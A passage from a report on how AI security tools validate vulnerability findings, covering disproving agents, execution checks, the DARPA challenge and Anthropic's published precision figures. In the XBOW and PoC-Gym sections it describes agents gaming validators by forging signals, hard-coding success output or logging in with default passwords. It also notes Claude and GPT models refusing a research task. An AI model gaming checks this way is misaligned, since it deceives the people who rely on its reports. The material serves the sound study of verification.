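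Li and colleagues say that Claude Code often reported suspicious code before it had fully checked whether the attack path was possible. Careful checking before reporting may therefore explain much of the gap, although the two agents also used different models. Codex also judged its own warnings. The human check probably covered all 44, since it took up to five true and five false warnings per tool and project, but the 94% is an average over all the tools.

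### An agent told to disprove

In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker (2026) describes an automated bug hunter that Thacker and a partner built, mainly with Anthropic's Claude models. Roughly 80% of its findings were false at first. That share fell to about 60% after they added an agent whose sole purpose was to disprove the hunting agents' claims.

The odds that a finding was real rose from 1:4 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Out of every 100 findings the disproving agent checked, 20 were real and 80 were false. If the agent kept all 20 real ones, it let about 30 false ones through. If it lost five of the real ones, it let 22 or 23 false ones through. Both cases fit the published figures, which don't include recall.

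In either case a reviewer reads 2.5 findings for each real one instead of five. That helps, but the ratio is still far below the 36 needed for 90% precision.

The disproving agent probably made the bot miss some real flaws. Before Thacker and his partner added it, the bot revisited its own conclusions in long loops, and sometimes one agent proved that a flaw was exploitable after another had decided it was not.

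Thacker also counts 112 of 126 findings (89%) as confirmed. The 112 include 35 flaws that others had already reported and some reports still under review. The bot still produces "plenty of false positives", so the 126 are presumably what remained after further selection, and the 89% is weak evidence of how well the disproving agent works.

### Letting the checker read more

*Sifting the Noise* compares asking a model a single question with using three agent frameworks, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, which let a model work on a code project. Each framework ran with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat. The scanners had flagged 98.3% of the safe OWASP programs, and SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 did best at clearing them. The table compares that pairing with asking Claude Sonnet 4 a single question on three sets of findings.

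| Findings | Check | Real findings kept | False findings kept | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP programs | One question | not measured | 23% | unknown |
| OWASP programs | Agent | 78% | 6% | 12 |
| Java projects | One question | 14 of 19 | 12 of 31 | 1.9 |
| Java projects | Agent | 14 of 19 | 10 of 28 | 2.1 |
| C and C++ projects | One question | 26 of 28 | 14 of 22 | 1.5 |
| C and C++ projects | Agent | 27 of 28 | 1 of 22 | 21 |

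The agent's large advantage on the OWASP programs almost disappeared on real Java projects. It returned on the C and C++ projects, but the false findings there were unusually easy to refute. At least 12 of the 22 claimed that a program never used a particular variable, so the agent only had to find where the program used it. The ratio of 21 is also very uncertain because it depends on one surviving false finding.

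The researchers then gave the model, in a single question, exactly the files that the agent had opened on the C and C++ projects. It recognised 8 of the 22 false findings, no more than it had without those files. So having the right files was not enough, and the agent's advantage came from working through the code in steps. When the researchers stopped the agent from opening other files, it returned "unknown" in 26 cases that it had previously judged correctly.

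A tool can have a good likelihood ratio and still dismiss most of the real flaws. On the Java projects, OpenHands with GPT-5 removed 28 of 30 false findings, the highest share of any combination, but it also dismissed 12 of 18 real ones. Its likelihood ratio was 5, more than twice that of SWE-agent with Claude.

The 22% of real OWASP flaws that SWE-agent dismissed were concentrated in a few categories. It dismissed at most 2.4% of the command, database and script injection flaws, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws. The researchers think it may have treated many of the encryption and hashing findings as advice on good practice. Some of these dismissals may reflect a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability, like the one over curl's reports. A team could let the agent dismiss injection findings and send all other findings straight to a person.

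With DeepSeek Chat, SWE-agent did slightly worse than asking the model a single question. In 145 cases, the model correctly judged a program safe when asked the single question, but the agent called it vulnerable. The agent had often stopped checking the reported flaw and started looking for others, such as error messages that reveal too much.

### Safe code that looks dangerous

The Claude and GPT models in that comparison date from 2025. *The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, reports a test of 12 models, some of them much newer. AWS built its Deception Benchmark from 14,822 code samples, 9,695 of which count towards the score. About half contain a real flaw. The rest look just as suspicious but include a protection that stops the attack, such as a network rule that blocks the attacker's connection. While writing the samples, AWS tried them on leading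 models and discarded the ones that were easy to judge or made them harder.

The models had to answer in one pass, without tools. AWS tried asking them directly and asking them for proof of an exploit, but nothing ran the exploit.

| Model | Prompt | Safe code flagged | Real flaws missed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 81.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof | 10.1% | 33.6% | 6.6 |
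| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 92.5% | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof | 58.6% | 23.1% | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct | 95.7% | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proof | 32.5% | 16.4% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 41.5% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof | 24.9% | 16.8% | 3.3 |

When asked directly, every model except Claude Opus 5 flagged about three quarters or more of the safe samples. Asking for proof reduced the false alarms, but the models then missed 7% to 44% of the real flaws. AWS's minimum for practical use is a rate below 10% for both errors, which would mean a likelihood ratio of at least 9. None of the 24 combinations of model and prompt reached it.

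Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 flagged less than half as much safe code as Opus 4.8 when AWS asked directly, but GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than the older GPT-5.4 when AWS asked for proof. The comparison may be unfair to the models that AWS used to filter out easy samples, because their test was then full of code they had already misjudged. AWS mentions GPT-6 Astra in its post but didn't test it.

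Samples that remain after this filtering are harder than typical code, so the ratios may be too low for warnings from a conventional scanner. They are more relevant to a model checking its own findings, because the model has already misjudged each of its false findings once, much as a leading model misjudged, or at least had difficulty with, each safe sample in the benchmark.

AWS argues, without having tested it, that more passes won't help a model that can't recognise a working protection, because each pass repeats the same judgement. The results in *Sifting the Noise* suggest that this is too strong for agents, since the same model correctly dismissed far more false C and C++ findings when it could search the code. But searching can't help if the model ignores what it finds, and models flagged some of AWS's samples even though the network rule that stopped the attack was right beside the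 code.

### What a checker takes on trust

A checker usually receives an argument along with the code, and the argument may be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how wrong arguments affect 11 model configurations from four Chinese companies. They took real C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix and attached notes like those a code analyser produces. Some notes gave a false assurance, for example that the program checks a value on line 12 when that line only returns an error code. Others raised a false alarm about a safe function. Reading the function was enough to refute either kind.

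Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, to separate the effect of a false note from that of having any note. DeepSeek's chat model caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. Of seven further models, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not cause similar losses. The chat model's accuracy on safe functions rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm directed it to the relevant code, where it found the protection.

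The assurances did not mislead two of the first four configurations, but those two called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. The effect also occurred in newer models, since the seven added later included 2026 releases such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

A finding is an alarm, so these results are fairly good news for a checker that only has to refute findings. The danger is that when one stage passes on a wrong explanation of why some code is safe, the next model may well accept it and repeat the mistake. Careful instructions did not reliably prevent this. The best wording Liu and Gao found raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed when they repeated the test on new code.

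It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate call and then show the model which notes were wrong. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the chat model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances, and it did no harm when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain was not statistically significant.

### Elastic's triage agent

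Elastic had more trouble with alarms than Liu and Gao's results would suggest. In early versions of its triage agent, more than 30% of the analyses adopted the wording of an outside report without verifying it. A model can refute a false note by reading a short function, but whether a flaw in a large product is critical, as its reporter claims, depends on who could exploit it and how customers set the product up.

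The agent, which runs on Claude, first works through eight stages of questions, including who the realistic attacker is and whether they already have the access the flaw would provide. An adversarial reviewer then forms its own opinion from the original report before it sees the first analysis. It scores the severity separately, checks for signs that the first analysis copied the reporter's framing, and compares the recommendation with Elastic's past decisions on similar reports. If the reviewer rejects the conclusion, a security engineer gets both arguments. In testing, the review caught errors in roughly 15% of cases.

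Elastic tuned the agent on 300 past reports in five rounds, adding rules for the mistakes it found. Precision rose from 52% to 68%, and overall accuracy from 75% to 84%. Elastic doesn't say how much of this came from the adversarial review. It credits the largest gain to giving the agent the base rates, meaning how often engineers had accepted each type of report.

Some of the new rules worked less well on the full archive of more than 3,300 reports. For example, the agent was too sceptical about cross-site scripting and rejected valid reports of it. After further changes, it agreed with the engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. Those 764 came from the archive that Elastic had used for tuning, so agreement on new reports could be lower.

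Elastic doesn't give the share of valid reports among the 764, so the 85% agreement is hard to interpret. If only 15% were valid, an agent that rejected everything would also reach 85%. Elastic doesn't give recall either, but for the 300-report sample, 68% precision and 84% accuracy limit what it could be for a given share of valid reports. Recall would be about 38% if a fifth of the reports were valid, 68% if a quarter were, and 88% if 30% were.

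An engineer still makes the final decision on every report, so Elastic can recover a valid one that the agent would have rejected, but only if the engineer reads it carefully enough to disagree.

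## Does demanding a working demonstration remove false findings?

Every rereading check relies on a model's judgment, and a model that misjudges a piece of code once will often misjudge it again. An execution check requires the agent that claims a flaw to demonstrate it, and the tool drops the claim if the demonstration fails. In the strictest version, ordinary code with no AI runs the test and decides the result. GitHub likewise requires people to include a working proof of concept with each report.

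### What counts as evidence

XBOW is a company whose AI agents search websites and other software for flaws by attacking them. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, describes how XBOW checks the flaws its agents report.

The simplest evidence is a secret string, which testers call a canary or a flag. Before the agent starts, the tester generates the string at random and plants it where no outsider should be able to read it, such as a file on the server, a database record or a page on the internal network. An agent that returns the string has probably got past some protection, and the checking code only has to compare two strings. In XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, customers who plant their own string inside an application use a privileged account to confirm that it exists and is private.

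A browser can confirm cross-site scripting without help from the website's owner. The agent supplies a web address that supposedly makes the site run an attacker's script. The checking code opens the address in an automated browser, waits for the pop-up message the script should produce, and checks that the message came from the target site.

Timing can reveal an SQL injection. The agent writes two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. The checking code, rather than the agent, sends both and measures the difference in response time. The agent can adapt the requests to the site more flexibly than a conventional scanner can, for example by encoding them in the form the site expects.

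For programs written in C or C++, the evidence is usually a crash. These programs can read or write outside the memory they have reserved, often with no visible effect. A memory-error detector adds checks during compilation and stops the program at the first bad access. The agent supplies an input, and the checking code runs the program on it and looks for the detector's error message.

Requiring stronger evidence can remove more false findings, but it may also remove real ones. To confirm that an attacker can read any file on a server, a tester could ask the agent for either a request that returns the server's password file or a script that returns whichever file the checking code requests. Dolan-Gavitt says the first option lets in more false claims. The script is harder to fake, but an agent that has found a real flaw may fail to write it.

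### XBOW's search of public software

Dolan-Gavitt argues for such checks from base rates. Because vulnerabilities are rare, a check on claimed ones has to be extremely accurate. Accuracy matters even more in a large search, where every failed attempt is another chance for a false claim. Letting agents run commands did not solve the problem by itself. One agent mistook its own machine's password file for the target's because a quoting error in its command made it read the local file.

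XBOW applied its checks to Docker Hub, a public library of container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. It collected about 25 million repositories and ranked them by how likely each was to be a realistic web application, based on download counts, stars, size and the date of the last update. It also used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assess whether the contents looked like a web application, whether the project was mature, and whether the planned attacks made sense for it. XBOW then planted secrets in the chosen images and attacked each image 100 times for each of several kinds of flaw.

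By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities, and about 650 more had yet to be reported. Dolan-Gavitt said that finding maintainers and sending them the reports was the hardest part to automate. About half of the reported flaws were cross-site scripting, which a browser can confirm easily, so the mix probably reflects which flaws XBOW could check as well as which were common.

The talk's slides don't show how many of the 174 the maintainers accepted, so "zero false positives" is the checks' goal, not a measured precision. At that point, 22 had received a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

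Dolan-Gavitt concluded that language models could not yet be trusted to validate their own findings. He said this might change, since Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that verified their own work. The position in a later podcast episode, XBOW's *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, is that checks by ordinary code remain essential, but models may eventually replace some of them.

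### Passing a check without finding a flaw

Agents sometimes satisfied XBOW's checks without finding a flaw, because the expected signal was easier to produce. One version of the cross-site scripting check did not examine the type of address the agent supplied, so an agent could submit one that contained its own script and never involved the site. Another ran its browser with a standard protection between websites switched off, which let an agent tamper with the browsing history. A third accepted a particular message in the browser's log as proof, and an agent produced that message.

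A planted secret is hard to fake because the agent can't produce it without reading it. A random identifier of the usual kind has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so even a trillion guesses would almost certainly fail. But the agent can still reach the secret in a trivial way. XBOW had to change the default passwords on its Docker Hub targets because many agents simply logged in as the administrator.

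The risk is greater when the agent writes the success test itself. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) asked three models from 2025 to write programs demonstrating 20 known flaws in Java projects. To pass, a program had to finish without an error and print a success marker. In most runs it also had to reach the end of a suspected attack path that a conventional scanner had mapped. Of 338 runs, 116 passed, but only 65 of those reached the vulnerable code.

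Some of the other 51 programs contained a hard-coded result. Others included their own imitation of the flawed code and attacked that. Some printed the success message whatever happened, or created the expected file by using the software as intended. Successes were more often genuine in runs that had to follow a suspected path (67%) than in the rest (42%). All 20 flaws were real, so the 51 programs were bad demonstrations of true findings, but an agent could use the same tricks to "prove" a false one.

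In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents handle false bug reports. They collected 192 bug reports, half of them true, on seven large programs, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. They asked the agents to produce a working demonstration of each bug or say that none was possible, then checked the demonstrations by hand.

AnyPoC divides the work of checking a reported finding among several agents. One agent checks the facts in the report, and another writes and runs the demonstration. A separate checker, which never sees the writer's reasoning, copies the demonstration into a fresh environment and runs it again. It has instructions to trust only its own results, and it rejects demonstrations that depend on an unrealistic setup. Because the checker is also a model, AnyPoC relies partly on rereading as well as on running the demonstration.

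In the table, the likelihood ratio compares how often each system offered a demonstration, good or bad, for true and for false reports.

| System | True reports with a valid demonstration | True reports with only an invalid one | False reports with a "demonstration" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 of 96 | 51 of 96 | 92 of 96 | 1.0 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 14 of 96 | 4.9 |
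| Codex | 47 of 96 | 40 of 96 | 82 of 96 | 1.1 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 of 96 | 2 of 96 | 4 of 96 | 16 |

For the ordinary agents, a demonstration was almost no evidence that a report was true. With the separate checker, the likelihood ratio of 16 would raise precision from 20% to 80%, and the ratio of 4.9 would raise it to 55%.

These ratios may make AnyPoC look better than it is, because it had already rejected 48 of the false reports in an earlier search. The other 48 were outsiders' reports that the projects' developers had rejected. AnyPoC wrongly accepted eight of these with Claude Code but only one with Codex, so the Codex result does not depend on the reports AnyPoC had already rejected.

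Running ordinary Claude Code twice on every report cost about as much as AnyPoC, roughly five dollars a report, and demonstrated nearly as many true bugs (56 compared with 62). But only 22% of its demonstrations were valid (82 of 366), compared with 76% of AnyPoC's (62 of 82). AnyPoC's second check mainly saved the work of sorting valid demonstrations from invalid ones.

### What a demonstration can't settle

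A demonstration shows that a program does something, but someone still has to decide whether the program should do it. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of software for home storage devices, which is often designed to let users read every file on the device. An agent could prove that it had read a planted file there without having found a flaw. Developers classed two of the bugs that AnyPoC demonstrated as intended behaviour, although they improved the documentation as a result. Most of the OSS Scanner findings that curl received came with code to reproduce them, but the maintainers accepted only 5 of 45 as vulnerabilities.

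False findings of this kind always pass an execution check. If they make up 1 in 20 of the false findings, even a check that never makes a technical mistake can raise a queue's precision from 20% to at most 83%.

Other real flaws have no simple proof. For example, a customer who changes a number in a site's web address may see another customer's order. Code can confirm that the order appeared, but not whether it was supposed to be private. The same applies to flaws in business logic, the rules about what users may do, such as how many times a customer can use a discount code.

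Planted secrets can cover part of this gap if a person puts them in the right places. XBOW's testers placed them in other users' private profile fields and in areas reserved for administrators. Using this method, an agent found a way around the permissions in Redmine, a project management program. But the method works only for flaws that reveal something private, so it would miss a flaw that lets an attacker delete another user's order without seeing it.

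XBOW (2026) says that it validates findings about complex business logic against a generated threat model, a description of who might attack the system and how. This check again depends on judgement, so it has some of the weaknesses of rereading.

Agents can sometimes devise a test where there seems to be none. AnyPoC found a fault in Firefox that slowed certain calculations without causing an error or a wrong answer, so no crash detector would have caught it. Its demonstration timed a faulty case at 165 milliseconds and a normal one at 5.

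### Real flaws lost for lack of proof

Even with its extra agents, AnyPoC failed to build a valid demonstration for 34 or 35 of the 96 true reports, depending on the model. A team that discarded every report without a valid demonstration would have lost those true reports. AnyPoC succeeded for only about half of the 48 true reports that came from outsiders.

Some of the loss comes from the effort of building a demonstration. An agent can suspect a flaw just by noticing a risky line of code, but to prove it, the agent has to trace whether outside input can reach that line, build the program, write an input and run it, often many times. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, measured the difference in 300 runs of Qwen3.8-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on open-source projects. Verifying a suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming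 it, and verification used 73.8% of the running time. A model sorted the steps into forming and verifying suspicions and counted unclear steps as verification, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

On average, a run formed 32 suspicions and started to verify 24, but abandoned 63% of those attempts without reaching a conclusion. It therefore settled about nine, and any real flaws among the other 23 stayed undiscovered.

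False suspicions can take more effort than true ones. An agent can stop working on a real flaw once it demonstrates the attack, but a false suspicion never yields a demonstration, so the agent has to prove that the attack is impossible or decide when to give up. Zhang and colleagues used this to help software owners slow down attackers' agents. They inserted five decoys into each copy of the code. Each decoy imitated a real past vulnerability, but its dangerous operation was behind a condition that no input could meet. Proving that no input could meet it from the code alone would require solving the kind of mathematical problem that protects encrypted messages, but the owner keeps the numbers that make the proof easy.

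Across 33 projects, five models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities with the decoys than without them. The agents spent 31% to 52% of their output on decoys, and the models that spent the most had the largest relative drop in real flaws found. The decoys reduced recall but not precision, because the study accepted only inputs that crashed the program under a memory-error detector, and the decoys produced no confirmed findings.

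Warning the agent about the decoys helped only partly. Qwen3.8-Flash found 60.4% fewer flaws when it knew nothing about the decoys and 37.2% fewer when it had been warned, compared with an agent that got the same warning on code without decoys. The warning also made it find fewer flaws in code without decoys, probably because it became suspicious of real ones. Zhang and colleagues ran each setting once and tested only open-weight models, because Claude and GPT models refused the task. Stronger models may give up on decoys sooner.

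Ordinary code also contains harmless passages that look dangerous, though they are rarely this hard to refute. A rereading check can save money by rejecting the obviously harmless ones before anyone tries to build a demonstration. AnyPoC's first agent does this. It rejected one report about Wasmtime, a program that runs code in a portable format, after finding that the rules of the Rust language had changed to allow the supposed error.

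### Penalties in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a competition that tested demonstrations and penalised wrong submissions. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams found and repaired vulnerabilities for about 143 hours without human help. The 48 scored tasks contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of them written by the organisers. A system earned up to two points for an input that caused a reproducible crash and up to six for a patch that fixed a flaw.

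The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), as the competition is known, multiplies a system's score on each task by

$$1 - (1 - r)^4$$

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A system with 90% accuracy loses 0.01% of its points, one with 50% accuracy loses about 6%, and one with 20% accuracy loses 41%. Crash inputs that don't reproduce count as inaccurate, and so do most unsuccessful or superfluous patches. Extra inputs that trigger the same crash cost nothing.

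This penalty is mild compared with the burden of false reports on a maintainer, who would waste half of all reviews at 50% accuracy. It still changed the ranking. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a study of the competition, that the team from Theori lost 16.3 points and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without any penalties, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by about 227 points to 220. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5 points, and each of the other five teams lost about one point or less. Trail of Bits (2025) put its own accuracy at 90%.

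Patches lowered accuracy the most. Theori's crash inputs were 61.8% accurate and its patches 31.7%, while Fuzzing Brain's were 80.0% and 23.3%. The large penalties came mostly from bursts of invalid submissions on a few tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often these systems invented flaws.

Strict proof rules also made teams miss real flaws. One vulnerability in systemd, a core part of many Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some teams' systems ran it once and discarded a valid proof. The usual memory-error detector could not catch another flaw. Several teams had included the right detector, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly. Teams can correct these engineering mistakes if they learn about them, but in ordinary use nobody else knows which flaws are real.

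The competition also compared two ways of checking warnings: producing a crash and relying on a model's judgement. The organisers asked the systems to assess 13 warnings like those from a conventional scanner, eight valid and five false. Trail of Bits answered only when a crash matched the warning, so it answered once, correctly. Team Atlanta, the overall winner, used the same rule and answered eight times, but twice it matched a crash to a false warning. Two teams that relied mainly on a model's judgement assessed more of the warnings and got 10 and 9 of the 13 right. The teams that waited for a crash could not identify any of the five false warnings as false, since failing to produce a crash doesn't show that a warning is wrong.

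## How precise are self-checking vulnerability finders in use?

The AI Cyber Challenge's organisers could score every submission because they already knew of most of the flaws. A company that searches ordinary software does not know the flaws in advance, so it can measure its tool's precision only on findings that people have examined.

Anthropic publishes running totals of these examinations. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The partners used it to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software, and the totals cover this second search.

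### What the model checks before a person looks

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic ran its early searches. The model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Starting with the highest-rated files, separate copies of the model then take one file each, which makes them less likely to find the same bug. Each copy works in a container with no internet access that holds the program and its source code. It reads the code for possible bugs and can run the program any number of times to test them. It then either concludes that there is no bug or writes a report that includes a working demonstration.

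A fresh copy of the model then receives the report and is asked to confirm that the bug is "real and interesting". The stated purpose of this rereading check is to discard bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

The demonstration probably removes more of the false findings, at least when the flaw is a memory error, because a detector can show whether the error happened. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all 112 were genuine. A tool with 97% precision would produce 112 genuine findings in a row only about 3% of the time.

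About two thirds of the catalogued vulnerabilities that Anthropic has published from its search are memory errors. The rest include faulty certificate checks and login bypasses, which no detector can confirm, so the model has to judge its own demonstration.

Anthropic has not published how many findings either step rejects, and it is unclear whether every finding went through both. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before any triage, so some candidates may be only suspicions.

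Without those numbers, nobody outside Anthropic can work out the self-check's likelihood ratio. To reach the 94% precision Anthropic now reports, the self-check would need a ratio of about 65 if 20% of the model's first suspicions were real, and about 16 if half were. None of the rereading checks tested on real projects came near 65. So either the model's suspicions are much better than those of older tools, or running the program removes most of the false alarms.

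### What the outside firms confirmed

Anthropic sends candidates to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. The table combines the May totals with the November totals from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
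| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2% is more informative than most vendors' figures because it describes the findings before outside reviewers removed the false ones. But those reviewers have seen only 17% of the candidates, so overall precision could be anywhere from 16%, if all the rest are false, to 99%, if all the rest are real.

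The reviewed findings are not a random sample. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Anthropic sent the most severe bugs to reviewers first. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates (27%) high or critical. Reviewers had by then assessed 1,752 of those, which made up about 92% of all reviewed findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo, a software supply chain company that collected the May figures, therefore warned that the 90.8% might describe only the best candidates.

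The totals offer some evidence against that. Subtracting the 1,752 from the 1,900 leaves about 148 findings that the model had rated medium or low, and about 94% of those were real. Subtracting the May totals from the November ones leaves 4,476 later reviews, which confirmed 95.7% of the findings. The confirmed share should have fallen if the firms had started with the best candidates and worked down.

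It could have risen for other reasons, though. Newer models contributed some of the later candidates, and reviewers may still have been getting the most severe candidates first. Anthropic also doesn't explain on the dashboard how it chooses among findings of equal severity. If it favours those with the clearest demonstrations, the unreviewed ones could be much less reliable.

The backlog is growing. Between the two dates the models produced about 91 new candidates a day, and the firms reviewed about 27.

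### Real, but not always new or worth fixing

The confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. Anthropic counts them because it relies on the firms' verdicts, and only the maintainers can decide later whether a bug deserves a fix. It calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

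In a smaller test, penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, assessed 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version of OSS Scanner, the Anthropic service that later scanned curl. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Precision was 99% counting duplicates as correct and 88% otherwise. If the same share of the dashboard's confirmed findings were duplicates, about 83% of the reviewed findings would be both real and new.

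The number of "won't fix" findings could matter more, but nobody has published it. Curl's maintainers accepted only 11% of OSS Scanner's findings as vulnerabilities, but a firm that checked only whether each bug was real would have measured its precision at 91%, close to the dashboard's figure.

### Inflated severity

The model is much less reliable at rating how serious its findings are than at telling whether they are real. Of the 1,752 high or critical findings assessed by May, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were still high or critical after review. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. The rates may differ because the early reports were unusually clear cases, or because the two counts treated invalid findings differently.

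Maintainers lowered the severity ratings further. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, looked at the findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own software, but the outside firms had less reason to and also lowered many ratings.

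Echo got a similar result from its count of 27 catalogued vulnerabilities. Claude had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. It had rated eight as critical, and only one of those stayed critical.

The mistakes come from facts outside the code. Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical because an attacker could take control of other customers' workflows. Temporal's maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. A flaw in the storage server MinIO was also first rated critical. An outside firm lowered the rating to high and the maintainers lowered it to medium, because the attack required the system's main administrative key and gave only read access.

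Anthropic's ledger shows the severity ratings but not the factors behind them, so outsiders can't tell where Claude goes wrong, as Garrity complained in June in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. For a team that works from the top of the list, accurate ratings matter almost as much as precision. If nine in ten findings are real but only six in ten are as serious as claimed, the team will spend much of its time on the wrong ones.

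### More withdrawals than fixes

Garrity's best-known criticism is that withdrawals and duplicates outnumbered fixes in the ledger in September, which led Garrity to doubt the 91.4% precision that Anthropic claimed at the time. The ledger then had 2,736 entries, with 202 marked as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. By November it had 7,349 entries, with 217 fixed, 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

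Only some of the 419 withdrawals can be findings that were wrong. Each ledger entry is a digital fingerprint of the finding's text, so editing the text creates a new entry and Anthropic withdraws the old one. Anthropic also withdraws findings that turn out to repeat a known issue. It does not say how many withdrawals had each cause.

The duplicates seem to come almost entirely from reports that no firm had reviewed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on October 8 Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. The November dashboard listed 3,225, after Anthropic had found many duplicates and stopped counting them. Adding the ledger's 1,654 duplicates gives 4,879, close to the October figure.

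If that is right, the duplicates have little bearing on the 94.2%, which is based on reviewed findings. But about a third of the reports sent directly, without review, repeated another of Anthropic's own reports, even though Anthropic had assigned the agents different files partly to avoid duplicates.

Some accurate reports are also useless because they arrive too late. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws listed in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier case, another company had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

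### What patch counts measure

By November, the dashboard showed that maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to them, about 12%. The ledger showed only 217 fixes. Garrity noticed the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Ledger entries are revealed in stages, which may account for some of the gap, but the dashboard includes no explanation. Between September and November, the dashboard count rose by 208 and the ledger count by 15, so the apparent pace of patching depends on the source.

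Neither total is a good estimate of precision. A patch is fairly strong evidence that a bug was real, but the lack of one may mean only that nobody has had time to fix the bug. Anthropic wrote in May that high and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, collected fix rates from several programmes, including some that predate language models. One is syzbot, which automatically tests the Linux kernel and reports the crashes it causes. Developers fixed 26% of its reports within 90 days. The fix rate for Anthropic's firm-reviewed reports is similar, at 25%, so a low fix rate is compatible with a tool that finds mostly real bugs.

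In the three weeks after Anthropic offered its commercial scanner to business customers, they used a Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Open-source maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says much of the difference arises because open-source fixes depend on volunteers, who must follow a formal disclosure process for code that many other people use.

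The fix rate for reports that Anthropic sent directly was 5%, a fifth of the rate for reviewed ones. False findings may explain some of the difference, but the direct reports were also less serious. Claude had rated only 175 of the first 1,129 as high or critical. Many were probably also recent, since the ledger grew by 4,613 entries between Garrity's two counts. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in targets, severity and age, so comparing their fix rates doesn't isolate the effect of review.

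### curl and wolfSSL

Results have varied widely between projects. Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl. Garrity's summary lists three false positives, one bug that was not a vulnerability, and one confirmed vulnerability, which the title of Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) refers to. That is a precision of 20%, or 40% if the ordinary bug counts as a correct finding.

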